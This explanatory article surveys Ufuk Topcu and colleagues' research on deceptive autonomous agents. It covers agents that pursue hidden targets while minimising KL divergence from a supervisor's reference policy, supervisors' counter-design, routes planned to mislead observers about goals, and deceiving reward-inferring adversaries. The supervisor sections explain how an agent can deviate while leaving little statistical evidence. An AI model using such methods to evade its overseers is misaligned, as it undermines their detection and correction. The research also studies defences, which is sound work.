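# Ufuk Topcu's research on deception by autonomous systems

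## What the research studies and what it means by deception

Ufuk Topcu is a control theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who has worked since 2018 on mathematical models of deception by autonomous systems. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft or a power grid, so that it behaves as its designer wants. In the deception papers, the system is an agent (a robot, a vehicle or a program) that has a goal while an observer watches it. The papers cover how the agent should act to reach its goal and leave the observer with the wrong idea. Some also cover what the observer can do about it.

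Topcu earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering at Berkeley in 2008 and, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Ufuk Topcu* page, combines control theory with reinforcement learning and formal methods, a field that uses mathematical proof to check how systems behave. Topcu wrote the first general model of deception with Melkior Ornik. Ornik was a postdoctoral fellow in Austin in 2017 and 2018, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Melkior Ornik* page, and then moved to Illinois. Mustafa Karabag, the lead author on agents that deceive a supervisor, finished a doctorate at Texas in 2023 and stayed as a postdoctoral fellow. Yagiz Savas led the work on onlookers who try to guess where an agent is heading. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), written with researchers at Georgia Tech and the US Military Academy at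 West Point, deals with adversaries who infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) found that most formal definitions of deception fitted a single application, such as cyberattacks on networked controllers or the pursuit of a fleeing opponent. Game theorists had more general definitions, but these often covered a single round of play, with no agent moving or beliefs changing along the way. Ornik and Topcu set out to define deception so that they could study it with control theory's tools for making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Karabag gave a more practical reason for studying deception in a talk for the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Decision and Control Fall Seminar Series*, saying that an autonomous agent has to hide its intentions to keep operating in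 hostile surroundings.

The papers describe mostly defensive uses. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) gives the example of a delivery drone that avoids attack by misleading hostile onlookers about its destination. *The Partially Observable Games We Play for Cyber Deception* (Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2018) models a computer network defender who can play along with a detected intruder instead of blocking the intrusion at once. Military agencies paid for much of this research. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge grants from DARPA (the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research), the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Army Research Office. *Deception in Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) acknowledges support from DARPA and two Air Force bodies. The funders are interested in both using deception and preventing it, since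 the designer wants the drone and the network defender to deceive successfully but may want to stop the agent in the supervisor papers.

### Policies, paths and KL divergence

Most of these papers model the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action.

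A small example, adapted from one in Karabag, Ornik and Topcu's *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (2019), has four states. A delivery robot starts at a depot, and its trip ends at a warehouse, a shop or a yard. At the depot it can choose among three actions:

- The ring road always leads to the warehouse.
- The main road leads to the shop with probability 0.9 and, because of occasional diversions, to the yard with probability 0.1.
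- The back lane always leads to the yard.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The robot has a choice only at the depot, so its policy here consists of three numbers. A path is the sequence of states the robot passes through, and the policy and the MDP together determine the probability of each path. If the robot always takes the main road, it goes from depot to shop with probability 0.9 and from depot to yard with probability 0.1. Suppose it takes the back lane 11 times in 100 and the main road otherwise. The probability of ending in the yard rises to 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.1, or about 0.2, and the probability of ending in the shop falls to about 0.8. An observer who sees where the robot ends up, but not which road it chose, cannot tell from a single trip to the yard whether the robot took the back lane.

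Over many trips the two policies do look different, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures by how much. For two probability distributions Q₁ and Q₂ over the same outcomes x, it is

KL(Q₁ ‖ Q₂) = Σₓ Q₁(x) · log( Q₁(x) / Q₂(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes and the logarithm is the natural one. Outcomes to which Q₁ gives probability zero add nothing. In the supervisor papers Q₁ is the distribution of paths under the policy that the agent really follows, and Q₂ is the distribution under the policy that the supervisor expects. The divergence is zero when the two are the same.

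Take the main road as the expected policy and the occasional use of the back lane as the real one. There are two outcomes to count, yard and shop:

0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.9) ≈ 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.04.

A robot that always took the back lane would score 1 × log(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30. A robot that honestly keeps to the main road ends in the yard n times in a row with probability 0.1ⁿ = exp(−2.30n), which is one in a thousand for three trips. The mixed policy is far easier to excuse, but its small divergence adds up if the observer can watch for long enough. In a hundred honest trips, the chance that a fifth or more end in the yard is at most about 1 per cent.

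The divergence is infinite when the agent sometimes does what the expected policy never does. Suppose the expected policy is always to take the ring road. The yard then has probability zero under Q₂, so the formula divides by zero for any policy that ever leads there. However rarely the robot goes to the yard, one sighting there proves that it has left the expected policy. The order of the two distributions also matters. If the main road is the expected policy, a robot that always takes the back lane has a divergence of 2.30, because diversions could explain every trip. If the back lane is the expected policy and the robot takes the main road, the divergence is infinite, because a robot on the back lane never arrives at the shop.

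### Beliefs as part of the state

Ornik and Topcu's own model measures success by reward and does not use KL divergence. In an ordinary MDP, the agent collects a reward R(s, a) that depends on its state s and its action a, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Ornik and Topcu replace this with a reward L(s, B, a) that also depends on B, the observer's current belief. In their running example of a bank robbery, the same bank is worth robbing if the police expect the robbers elsewhere but is a trap if the police have guessed correctly.

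The belief can be about anything concerning the agent that matters to the observer, such as its goal, next action or position. A fixed rule gives the probability of each possible next belief, based on the agent's state and action and the observer's current belief. The observer is assumed to watch and learn but to take no actions and have no strategy, so the agent's problem can be treated as a single-player problem instead of a two-player game.

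To solve it, Ornik and Topcu enlarge the state so that the agent plans over pairs (s, B) instead of s alone. Each action affects both the agent's position and the observer's belief, and the model gives probabilities for both effects. A step away from the bank earns no reward itself, but it may be worth taking because it leads to a pair in which the police are looking in the wrong place. The enlarged model is again an MDP, so standard methods that aren't specific to deception can find its best policy. One of them is value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the best total reward obtainable from each state.

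Including the observer's belief in the model's state works only if the observer updates that belief from its current value and the latest events, without revisiting the whole history. Ornik and Topcu note that many estimation techniques work this way, including some forms of inverse reinforcement learning. Including beliefs also makes the model larger, since the number of states becomes the number of positions times the number of beliefs. In one of their examples, where the observer tries to track the agent's position on a grid of 25 squares, the enlarged model has 625 states.

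Often the agent knows its own position but cannot see what the observer believes, a case called a mixed-observability MDP. The agent starts with an estimated probability for each belief the observer might hold, updates these probabilities at every step using the observer's learning rule, and chooses the actions that do best on average over the possible beliefs. If it knows the observer's initial belief and the learning rule involves no chance, it can track the observer's belief exactly and loses nothing by not seeing it. If the initial estimate is badly wrong, the resulting policy may earn little reward. Exact solutions are also hard to compute, and Ornik and Topcu used an approximation in their simulation.

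That simulation puts the robbers on a grid with three possible targets, one of which is the true goal. The observer knows the three targets but not which one is the goal. For each time step at the goal, the agent earns 10 if the observer's guess is wrong and −10 if it is right. It earns nothing on any other square. At each step the observer keeps its current guess with probability 0.9. Otherwise it switches to one of the targets that the agent has just approached or reached, if there are any. If the agent takes the shortest route and stays at the goal, the observer eventually guesses correctly, and the agent's average reward tends to −10 per step, the lowest possible.

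The best deceptive policy earns an average reward of about 3.9 per step. In the run that Ornik and Topcu describe, the agent reaches its goal after eight steps and stays there, collecting 10 per step, until the observer guesses correctly. The agent takes one penalty, moves towards another candidate goal until the observer's belief changes, then returns and repeats the cycle. Maximising the reward over pairs of positions and beliefs produced this routine, which nobody had programmed.

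Ornik and Topcu then varied what the agent knew and what it could do. An agent that could not see the observer's beliefs earned less than the fully informed one, but still far more than an agent taking the direct route. An agent unsure how fast the observer learned, or how large the reward at the bank would be, planned for the worst case and averaged a reward of about 3.5. Forbidding the agent to enter one of the two false targets made almost no difference, since it could feint towards the other, but forbidding both cut its reward sharply.

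The comparison favours deception in two ways. The direct policy does not account for being watched, so it is easy to beat. The observer is also easy to fool because it has no memory of earlier rounds, so the same feint keeps working. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge this and add that one could design a smarter adversary. The example does show that a general planning method, given a reward that depends on beliefs, produces behaviour that most people would recognise as deceptive.

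The definition may also cover behaviour that isn't deception. Ornik and Topcu count an agent as deceptive if it chooses a better policy by using what it knows about how the observer learns or how the observer's beliefs affect the agent's reward. The definition does not require the observer to believe something false. If the reward were higher when the observer guessed correctly, an agent that signalled its goal honestly would also meet the definition. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a narrower dictionary definition of deceiving, which is to "deliberately cause (someone) to believe something that is not true". In the robbery, the two definitions coincide because the agent gets a higher reward when the observer's beliefs are false.

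Later papers define the observer and what it expects more precisely. In the work of Karabag and colleagues, the observer is a supervisor who has given the agent a reference policy. The agent pursues its own task while keeping its distribution of paths close to the one the supervisor expects. Savas and colleagues study an observer who has given no instructions, knows the possible goals and tries to guess the true one from the agent's route. The most recent of the three settings is a language game played by language models, where the evidence is what they say.

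## Mathematical results on deceiving a supervisor and designing against it

A supervisor who has told an agent how to behave can compare what the agent does with the instructions. Karabag and colleagues presented a model of this situation at a control conference in December 2019. Their longer journal version, *Deception in Supervisory Control*, added proofs and a result on how hard the supervisor's problem is.

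The reference policy carries out the supervisor's tasks, each of which is to reach certain states with at least a stated probability. The agent has a target of its own. Both sides know the MDP, and the supervisor sees the states the agent passes through but not the actions it chooses. Let Q_A and Q_S be the path distributions under the agent's real policy and the reference policy. The agent's problem is to choose the policy that solves

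minimise KL(Q_A ‖ Q_S), subject to Pr(the agent reaches its target) ≥ ν,

where ν is the success rate the agent needs. The supervisor's problem is to choose the reference policy that makes this minimum as large as possible while still completing the supervisor's tasks.

In the delivery example, the reference policy is to take the main road, which leads to the yard on 10 per cent of trips. If the robot needs to reach the yard on 20 per cent of trips, the best deceptive policy is the mixed one described earlier. Its divergence is 0.04, compared with 2.30 for always taking the back lane. Divergence falls as the robot takes the main road more often, so the best deceptive policy deviates only as much as the target requires.

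### Why a low divergence is hard to detect

In a talk at Illinois, Karabag presented deception as a hypothesis-testing problem. Suppose the supervisor has watched n trips and suspects a particular deceptive policy. In a likelihood-ratio test, the supervisor computes the log-probability of the record under that policy, subtracts its log-probability under the reference policy, and accuses the agent if the difference exceeds a threshold. No other test catches more deceivers for the same rate of false accusations. If the agent is following the deceptive policy, the difference averages n times the KL divergence, so the agent that minimises the divergence leaves the least evidence on average. This argument assumes the supervisor knows exactly which deceptive policy to test for. A real supervisor would usually have to consider many possible deviations and would need more trips.

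Karabag and colleagues give a second reason, based on Sanov's theorem, which concerns how often random samples look unlike the process that produced them. If an honest agent follows the reference policy for n trips, the chance that its record happens to meet the deceptive agent's target is roughly exp(−n·KL), where KL is the lowest divergence the deceptive agent can achieve while meeting that target. Among the honest records that do meet the target, the most likely kind looks just like the record of the best deceptive policy, so the deceptive agent is in effect imitating an honest agent that has been unusually lucky.

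By this formula, an honest robot's chance of producing such a record falls to 1 per cent after 2 trips if the deceiver always goes to the yard, and after about 100 trips if it follows the mixed policy. The formula is approximate and somewhat overestimates this chance. For the mixed policy, the exact binomial probability reaches 1 per cent after about 70 trips.

A supervisor could also ignore the route and count only how often the agent arrives at its target. Discarding information can never raise a KL divergence, so the divergence between the two arrival rates is a floor under the full one. If the reference policy reaches the target with probability r, the floor is

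ν · log(ν / r) + (1 − ν) · log((1 − ν) / (1 − r)).

For the delivery robot, the floor is 0.04, the same as the full divergence, because only the end of the trip can be observed. On a longer trip, the route can also reveal the agent's deception.

### Computing the best deception

The agent's problem is easy for a computer. Instead of working with action probabilities, Karabag and colleagues describe a policy by the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The constraints are then all linear. Visits entering a state must balance visits leaving it, and the probability of reaching the target is a sum of visits multiplied by transition probabilities. The divergence also splits into one term per state:

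KL(Q_A ‖ Q_S) = Σₛ x(s) · KL(agent's next state from s ‖ reference policy's next state from s),

where x(s) is the expected number of visits to s. Each term is a convex function of the visit counts, and so is their sum. A convex function has no false bottoms, so a solver that keeps moving downhill ends at the best policy.

The proof also shows that if the reference policy uses fixed action probabilities in each state, the best deceptive policy can too, so it need not depend on the time or on earlier events. The same method handles tasks with an order, such as collecting a parcel before delivering it, once the state includes the agent's progress.

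Karabag and colleagues computed the best deception on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips in another direction. Under the reference policy, the agent starts in the top-left corner, takes the quickest route to the supervisor's green squares, and strays onto a red square about once in 10,000 runs. The deceptive agent needs to reach the red square in 30 per cent of runs.

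The resulting policy steers left in the first steps, which could look like slipping. Near the left edge, the reference policy itself heads down, so the agent doesn't need to deviate there. The agent deviates again only near the red square. If it ends up near the green squares, it abandons the attempt because deviations there are too conspicuous.

The divergence is 2.662, so a supervisor would need only a couple of runs to become suspicious. With a looser reference policy, which reaches the red square about once in 1,000 runs, the divergence drops to 1.462. If the stated arrival rates are accurate, they alone imply a divergence of at least about 2.15 under the strict policy and 1.462 under the looser one. The agent's route therefore adds about 0.5 to the divergence under the strict policy and practically nothing under the looser one, where only the frequency of arrival gives the agent away.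 A supervisor who allows more freedom in the route may therefore be unable to use the route as evidence of deception.

Another simulation uses a street map of part of San Francisco, with intersections as states and roads as actions. The reference policy represents an average driver and comes from Google Maps traffic data. The agent is a covert patrol that must pass the intersection with the most crime on at least 90 per cent of its trips, while the average driver passes it on 28 per cent. Karabag and colleagues compared the policy with the lowest KL divergence with two policies that kept visit counts close to the average driver's by more ordinary measures of distance. They simulated 100 sets of 100 trips for each policy.

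An average driver was more likely to make the trips produced by the two alternative policies than those produced by the KL policy. But the KL policy's trips looked more like those of an average driver who happened to pass the intersection 90 per cent of the time, and they left the least evidence in a likelihood-ratio test. The same happened in a randomly generated MDP with 21 states. The test result is more a check on the method than a discovery, because the KL policy minimises the average of the quantity that the test measures.

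Even the least detectable policy can be easy to detect. Raising the probability of arrival from the average driver's 28 per cent to 90 per cent produces a KL divergence of at least 0.85 per trip, whatever route the patrol takes. Over 100 trips, an average driver would match the patrol's arrival record with a probability of at most exp(−85), so a supervisor who kept a record that long would detect the patrol.

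### Designing the reference policy

Suppose the supervisor requires the delivery robot to reach the warehouse or the shop on at least 90 per cent of trips, while the robot's own target is to reach the yard on 10 per cent. If the robot is instructed to take the main road, it can meet both targets by following its instructions exactly, with a divergence of zero. Instructions to take the ring road also meet the supervisor's requirement, but a single trip to the yard would then prove that the robot had disobeyed.

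Any reference policy that completes the supervisor's tasks and never reaches the agent's target is optimal in this sense, because the divergence is infinite. If such a policy exists, the supervisor can find it with a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The policy lets the supervisor prove disobedience afterwards but does not prevent it, so it offers little protection if the agent needs only one trip to the yard.

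On the grids, even an honest agent can slip onto a red square, so the supervisor can achieve only a finite divergence. Maximising that divergence is much harder than solving the agent's problem. Karabag and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single decision among three actions. The agent must end in one of two target states with certainty, so it has to take action C whatever the reference policy is.

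| Reference action | Probability of first target state | Probability of second target state | Probability of ending elsewhere | Divergence of an agent that takes C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The best reference policy always takes A. An even mix of A and B gives 1.20, which is lower than either action alone, so A and B are separate peaks. A search that starts near B can climb to B and stop there. Any continuous one-to-one change of variables keeps both peaks, so no such change can make the problem convex. Karabag and colleagues noted in an early draft that this difficulty remains even when the agent's policy is fixed, as it is here.

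The journal version proves that the supervisor's problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in its size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists expect is false. The proof starts from the set partition problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The problem is to decide, given a list of items and some overlapping groups of them, whether one can choose groups so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen group. In 1996 Matsui encoded this problem as minimising the product of two linear expressions under linear constraints. Karabag and colleagues built an MDP in which the supervisor has to solve Matsui's minimisation problem.

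In that MDP, the agent needs to reach a state w₁ half the time. Only one action achieves this, and it leads to w₁ or another state, w₂, with equal probability. If the reference policy reaches the two states with probabilities k₁ and k₂, the divergence is

½ · log(1 / (2k₁)) + ½ · log(1 / (2k₂)).

To make this large, the supervisor must make the product k₁k₂ small. The linear constraints come from the supervisor's tasks, which are many minimum probabilities for reaching other states.

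The difficulty in this construction comes from maximising the divergence while meeting many requirements at once. Long plans and uncertainty about the agent's response cannot be the cause, because the response is fixed and the only choice comes at the first step. Finding some reference policy that meets all the requirements takes only polynomial time.

NP-hardness concerns finding the exact optimum in the worst case. It does not rule out fast solutions to small or well-structured problems, or a fast method that always comes close to the optimum. The cases in the proof are also very different from anything an engineer would meet, because they involve the number n to the power n⁴, which has 437 digits even for n = 5, the smallest value allowed. In these cases, all the reference policies that complete the tasks give almost the same divergence, so a supervisor could pick any of them and lose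 practically nothing.

Karabag and colleagues offer two practical methods, one of which is a local search called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It splits the problem into a small problem for each state, solves these separately and adjusts the answers until they fit together. The researchers know of no guarantee that it converges in this setting. They tried it on a 4-by-4 grid where the agent needs to reach a red square with probability 0.3. Within a few tens of rounds, the search settled near a divergence of 0.150, with a reference policy that kept away from the red squares. When the reference policy suddenly did better against the deceptive policy the search was then considering, it did worse against the best possible deceptive policy, so a supervisor who prepares for one deviation can make another easier.

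The other method solves a simpler, relaxed problem in which the supervisor maximises the floor set by arrival rates instead of the full divergence. This means making the reference policy reach the agent's target as rarely as possible, which is again a linear programme. On the 4-by-4 grid it also gave 0.150. The agreement suggests, but does not prove, that no reference policy does much better there. The protection is still modest, since exp(−0.15n) takes about 30 runs to fall to 1 per cent.

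The relaxation does worse on the example with three actions. It selects B because B reaches the two target states 30 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for A, and it gets a divergence of 1.22 instead of 1.30. It does not account for the agent's need to reach the second state 60 per cent of the time, and A rarely leads there. The loss can be much larger. If A led to the second state only once in 1,000 times, and elsewhere correspondingly more often, its divergence would be about 3.9, but the relaxation would still select B.

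### What the supervisor has to know

These results assume that the supervisor specifies the probability of every action, but many instructions only forbid some actions and allow the rest. Karabag and colleagues cover this case by measuring the agent's divergence from the closest policy that the rules permit. The agent's problem stays convex if the agent can wander for only a limited time. Looser rules can only help the agent. For example, if the robot may choose freely between the ring road and the main road, the supervisor has to compare its record with that of a robot that always takes the main road, which would also follow the rules.

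The supervisor also needs an accurate model of the environment. Twenty trips to the yard out of 100 look suspicious only because the supervisor knows that diversions cause about ten. If the supervisor could not rule out a diversion rate of 20 per cent, an honest robot might produce the same record, and watching more trips would not help.

Successful deception also depends on what each side can see. A supervisor who saw which road the robot took would catch it the first time it used the back lane. *Exploiting Partial Observability for Optimal Deception* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2023) extended the research to deception under partial observations.

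To design a reference policy, the supervisor must also know the agent's target. The ring road is the best possible defence if the target is the yard, but if the target is the warehouse, it takes the robot there on every trip and the supervisor has nothing to detect. Karabag and colleagues did not address the case where the supervisor has to learn the target, which they left to future work.

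## Experiments with human and simulated observers

An observer without a reference policy can still assume that agents tend to take fairly direct routes, so each step is a clue to the agent's destination. Savas and colleagues based a model of the observer on this assumption, used it to plan deceptive routes, and tested the routes on people.

### How the observer guesses the goal

The observer begins with a prior probability for each possible goal, usually the same for all. For every goal G, the observer also has an idea of how an agent heading there would behave. Such an agent would minimise the expected total of

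c(s, a) − α · H(s),

where c(s, a) is the cost of a step, such as its length, and H(s) is the entropy of the agent's policy in state s, which measures how random its choice of action is. The number α is the efficiency parameter, although a larger α means that the observer expects less efficiency. With α close to zero, the observer expects only the cheapest routes. As α grows, detours become less surprising. If chance plays no part in the agent's movements, the observer gives each complete route a probability proportional to exp(−cost/α).

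Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal once the agent has moved from its starting state s₁ to a state s:

Pr(G | s₁, s) ≈ Pr(G) · exp(V_G(s) − V_G(s₁)) / Σ_G′ Pr(G′) · exp(V_G′(s) − V_G′(s₁)).

V_G(s) is roughly minus the cost of getting from s to G, measured in units of α. The observer therefore favours the goals that the agent has moved closer to since it started.

Suppose a delivery drone starts ten minutes from both a shop and a warehouse. Two minutes later it is eight minutes from the shop and twelve from the warehouse. If the observer considers only the shortest route to each, measured in minutes, the odds that the drone is going to the shop are exp(4/α) to 1. An observer with α = 1 is 98 per cent sure the drone is going to the shop, compared with 60 per cent for α = 10 and 51 per cent for α = 100.

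Nobody can mislead an observer who expects random behaviour, because no route, honest or deceptive, moves the observer's probabilities away from the prior. This also means the observer learns nothing from an honest route.

The formula uses the agent's start and current position but not the route between them. A person who saw the drone fly to the shop, turn round and come back might well draw a conclusion that the formula does not capture. The simplification makes planning much easier because each position has a single belief, which the agent can calculate before it sets out. Ornik and Topcu, by contrast, had to include the observer's belief in the model's state.

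### Exaggeration and ambiguity

Savas and colleagues give each position a cost that is low where the observer has the wrong idea. For exaggeration, the cost is

f(s) = 1 + Pr(true goal | s₁, s) − Pr(likeliest decoy goal | s₁, s).

The cost runs from 0, when the observer is certain of a decoy, to 2, when the observer is certain of the true goal. For ambiguity, the cost is instead the sum of the absolute differences in probability between every pair of goals, which is zero when all goals are equally likely.

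Suppose the drone's true destination is the warehouse and α = 1. Under exaggeration, the penalty is 1 at the start and falls to about 0.04 after the drone flies towards the shop for two minutes. Under ambiguity, the penalty is 0 at the start and rises to about 1.9 after the same flight. An exaggerating drone therefore heads for the shop, while an ambiguous one stays about equally far from the shop and the warehouse for as long as it can.

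The agent minimises its expected total cost while reaching the true goal with the highest possible probability. As in the supervisor's setting, the planner works with expected visit counts. Because every visit to a given position has the same cost, the problem is a linear programme, and the solver finds the best of all possible policies. A second linear programme then picks the quickest of the lowest-cost policies. Without it, the agent might stay indefinitely in positions where deception has no cost.

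On a small map with two goals, where each step costs 10, Savas and colleagues varied α, which sets what the observer expects. With α at 1 or below, an exaggerating agent only has to avoid the squares that an efficient agent heading for the true goal would cross. With α at 5 or 6, it has to move closer to the decoy to influence the observer. If the planner also discounts the cost of positions far from the start, the agent goes all the way to the decoy before turning back. From α = 20 upwards, it takes a shortest route. This is because exaggeration costs exactly 1 at every step if the two goals always look equally likely, so the policy with the fewest steps has the lowest total cost.

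An agent also needs spare time to deceive. In a simulation of Manhattan's road network, Savas and colleagues built travel-time distributions from Uber's speed data and required the agent to arrive within a time limit with probability 0.8. With a limit of 30 minutes, the agent took a shortest route. With 40 minutes, it crossed to the other side of the network as if heading for the decoy, then went to its true goal. The simulation shows that the planner can respect a time limit on a large map, but it had no human observers and so did not test whether the detour would fool anyone.

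### Tests with people

Savas and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They tested only exaggeration, which earlier research had found more deceptive than ambiguity. Each participant saw one route drawn on a grid, cut off at 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of its length, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Twenty people judged each combination of method and length.

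The first study tested four methods with 320 participants on a map with obstacles and two goals. The methods were the new one, the shortest route, a decoy-first heuristic that visits a decoy and then the true goal, and gradient descent, which improves the shortest route through small changes. The new method caused wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route and twice as often as gradient descent. It misled people up to the halfway point, whereas gradient descent revealed the goal after the first quarter. The decoy-first heuristic also did well, and Savas and colleagues claim no advantage over it on this map.

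Eighty people judged each method, so the tenfold ratio depends on at most eight wrong guesses about the shortest route. The statistical test for the effect of the method is also faulty as printed. It should have 3 degrees of freedom (the number of methods minus one) and 304 (the number of people minus the 16 conditions). Both the preprint and the version in the AAAI conference proceedings give F(2, 228), which fits the second study's design of three methods, 12 conditions and 240 people, so the numbers may have come from there by mistake. The error does not change how often people guessed wrongly, but it leaves the first study without a usable overall test.

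The second study had 240 participants, four goals and three methods, but no separate shortest route for comparison. Participants also named the second most likely goal. The new method beat the decoy-first heuristic on all three measures: wrong first guesses, confidence in them, and how often both guesses were wrong. The result is weakened by the fact that the heuristic's route was also the shortest one on this map, so the new method was in effect compared with an agent that made no attempt to deceive. One sentence in the paper attributes the shortest route to the new method, apparently by mistake.

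The new method did significantly better than gradient descent only when both guesses counted. Many people whom gradient descent misled on their first guess still named the true goal second. The difference would matter mainly to an observer who can guard two places at once.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that people guessed an agent's destination less accurately than a simulated observer did, even when the agent was not deceiving anyone. After a quarter of an honest route, their guesses were close to random. A high rate of wrong guesses early on is therefore weak evidence of deception unless people guess clearly better at the same point on an honest route.

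In *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do better when they know that the agent might be misleading them. The experiment used a team of agents that splits up among several goals, with deception measured by KL divergence. An exaggerating team moves away from the behaviour the observer expects for the true allocation and towards the behaviour expected for a decoy allocation. An ambiguous team minimises its largest divergence from any of the expected behaviours. The team deceives for a set number of steps and then goes straight to its goals, because the divergence could become infinite if the team had to match a decoy allocation to the end.

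Chen and colleagues recruited 320 people through Prolific, a service for finding study participants, and told half of them that the study was about deception. Each person saw five sample paths at successive stages and guessed two goals. A person's score was their confidence if both guesses were right, half that if one was right, and the negative of their confidence if neither was. Both kinds of deception, exaggeration and ambiguity, lowered the average score, especially before step 16 of 20, and exaggeration lowered it more. Telling people that the study was about deception made no consistent difference.

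This result applies only to a general warning, which doesn't indicate which goal to suspect instead. The participants got no practice and no feedback on earlier guesses. They also scored better when the team's real goals were near the start, a pattern the observer model doesn't account for. Chen and colleagues mirrored the map to check whether participants preferred one side of the screen, and the pattern remained. They suggest that people favour nearby goals, or that the routes to the farther goals stay ambiguous for longer. If people do favour nearby goals, an agent could exploit this by choosing a decoy close to its starting point.

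Many people took part in these studies, but they judged very few routes. Savas and colleagues used one map per study and one route per method. Their results show that those drawings misled people who saw them once, but give little indication of how the methods would compare on other maps or against a guard who watches the same vehicle every day.

### Observers who infer rewards

An adversary who infers a system's rewards through inverse reinforcement learning can work out which parts of it are worth attacking. Yerin Kim of Georgia Tech, with Karabag, Topcu and others, studied how to mislead such an adversary in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*. The first version, from January 2025, had two forms of deception, and the revision of January 2026 has three:

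- Diversionary deception leads the adversary to any wrong conclusion about the system's goals.
- Targeted deception leads the adversary to one particular wrong conclusion.
- Equivocal deception makes a real goal and a false one look equally likely.

The adversary's inference starts from how often the system takes each action in each state. Changing those frequencies changes the reward that the adversary infers. Kim and colleagues therefore add a deception term with weight β to the usual aim of maximising reward. If x stands for the frequencies under the chosen policy and x* for those under the best honest policy, diversionary deception maximises

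reward(x) + β · Σ (x − x*)²,

which pays the system for behaving differently in any direction. Targeted deception subtracts β times the squared distance from a set of frequencies that point to the chosen false goal. Equivocal deception subtracts β times the squared difference between total visits to real goals and total visits to decoys.

The weight β also limits how much reward a deceptive policy gives up. The honest policy earns no diversionary bonus, and the deceptive policy must do at least as well on the combined objective, so the reward it gives up cannot exceed the bonus it gains. Kim and colleagues prove such a limit for each form of deception, and each limit is proportional to β.

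Kim and colleagues tested the method in a simulated computer network with five agents. Each agent is in a normal, targeted, exploited or breached state and can wait, defend or reset itself. One or two agents do the real work and the others are decoys, with rewards 1 per cent as large. The adversary watches 500 runs of 500 steps each, infers the rewards and attacks the agent that looks most important. The table gives results for one real agent and an adversary that infers the rewards with a neural network. The results for each form are at the lowest weights that the researchers found to work.

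| Form of deception | Weight β | Attacks on the real agent, out of 100 | Attacks on the chosen decoy, out of 100 | Share of the best reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99 or 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | no decoy chosen | 98.04% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | 100 | 99.95% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 | 64 | 99.99% |

At these weights, the system kept at least 98 per cent of the best possible reward in every arrangement of real and decoy agents. The proved limits on lost reward are much higher than the actual losses. With two real agents and diversionary deception at β = 0.4, the limit was about a third, while the actual loss was under 1 per cent.

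A heavier weight on deception did not always protect the real agent better. With diversionary deception at β = 0.9, the adversary attacked the single real agent 42 times out of 100, about twice as often as if it had picked one of the five agents at random. Deception required little sacrifice partly because changing a decoy's behaviour is penalized a hundredth as much as making the same change in a real agent. A system without decoys might have to sacrifice much more.

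Kim and colleagues tried two other inference methods, and deception worked against all three. But all these adversaries assumed the system was honestly trying to earn reward. A suspicious adversary facing targeted deception could at least have ruled out the agent that looked most important, because that agent was never actually the most important one at the weights where the deception worked. Kim and colleagues leave the study of adversaries who expect and react to deception to future work.

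### Observers who intervene or learn

A wrong belief protects the agent only if it changes what the observer does. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, let the observer block the agent's way. Wesley Suttle and Jesse Milzman work at the US Army Research Laboratory, and their co-authors include Karabag and Topcu. The observer keeps the beliefs of the earlier model but can now place one obstacle, and chooses the obstacle i that maximises

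Σ_G b(G) · J_i(G),

where b(G) is the observer's probability for goal G and J_i(G) is what the trip to G would cost the agent with obstacle i in place.

The agent can respond by keeping this maximum low, which corresponds to ambiguity, or by leading the observer to choose an obstacle that does little harm on the way to the true goal, which corresponds to exaggeration. Either aim gives a cost for each position, so the same linear programmes find the policy. As in Ornik and Topcu's model, the observer's beliefs matter because they affect the agent's reward.

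Suttle and colleagues compared their method with the earlier one on two grids. On one, the earlier method's exaggerating agent made pointless detours towards goals that no obstacle could affect. The new method did best when the observer acted during what they call the critical deception window, when a small move greatly changes the observer's belief and the choice of obstacle changes the cost of the trip. On the first grid, the new method beat the earlier one during this window, which covers steps 1 to 5. On the second grid the window covers steps 19 to 30, but the earlier method's ambiguous routes were better after step 26. Outside the window the results were mixed, and the earlier method did better on the first grid. Two grids are too few to show how often such windows occur. Suttle and colleagues also acknowledge that the observer still assumes the agent isn't trying to deceive it.

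In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences simulated an observer that learns over 400 consecutive trips on grids with five possible goals. The observer is a neural network first trained on honest routes. On each trip it sees between 40 and 60 per cent of the route and guesses the goal. It then receives the full route and the true goal, and adjusts.

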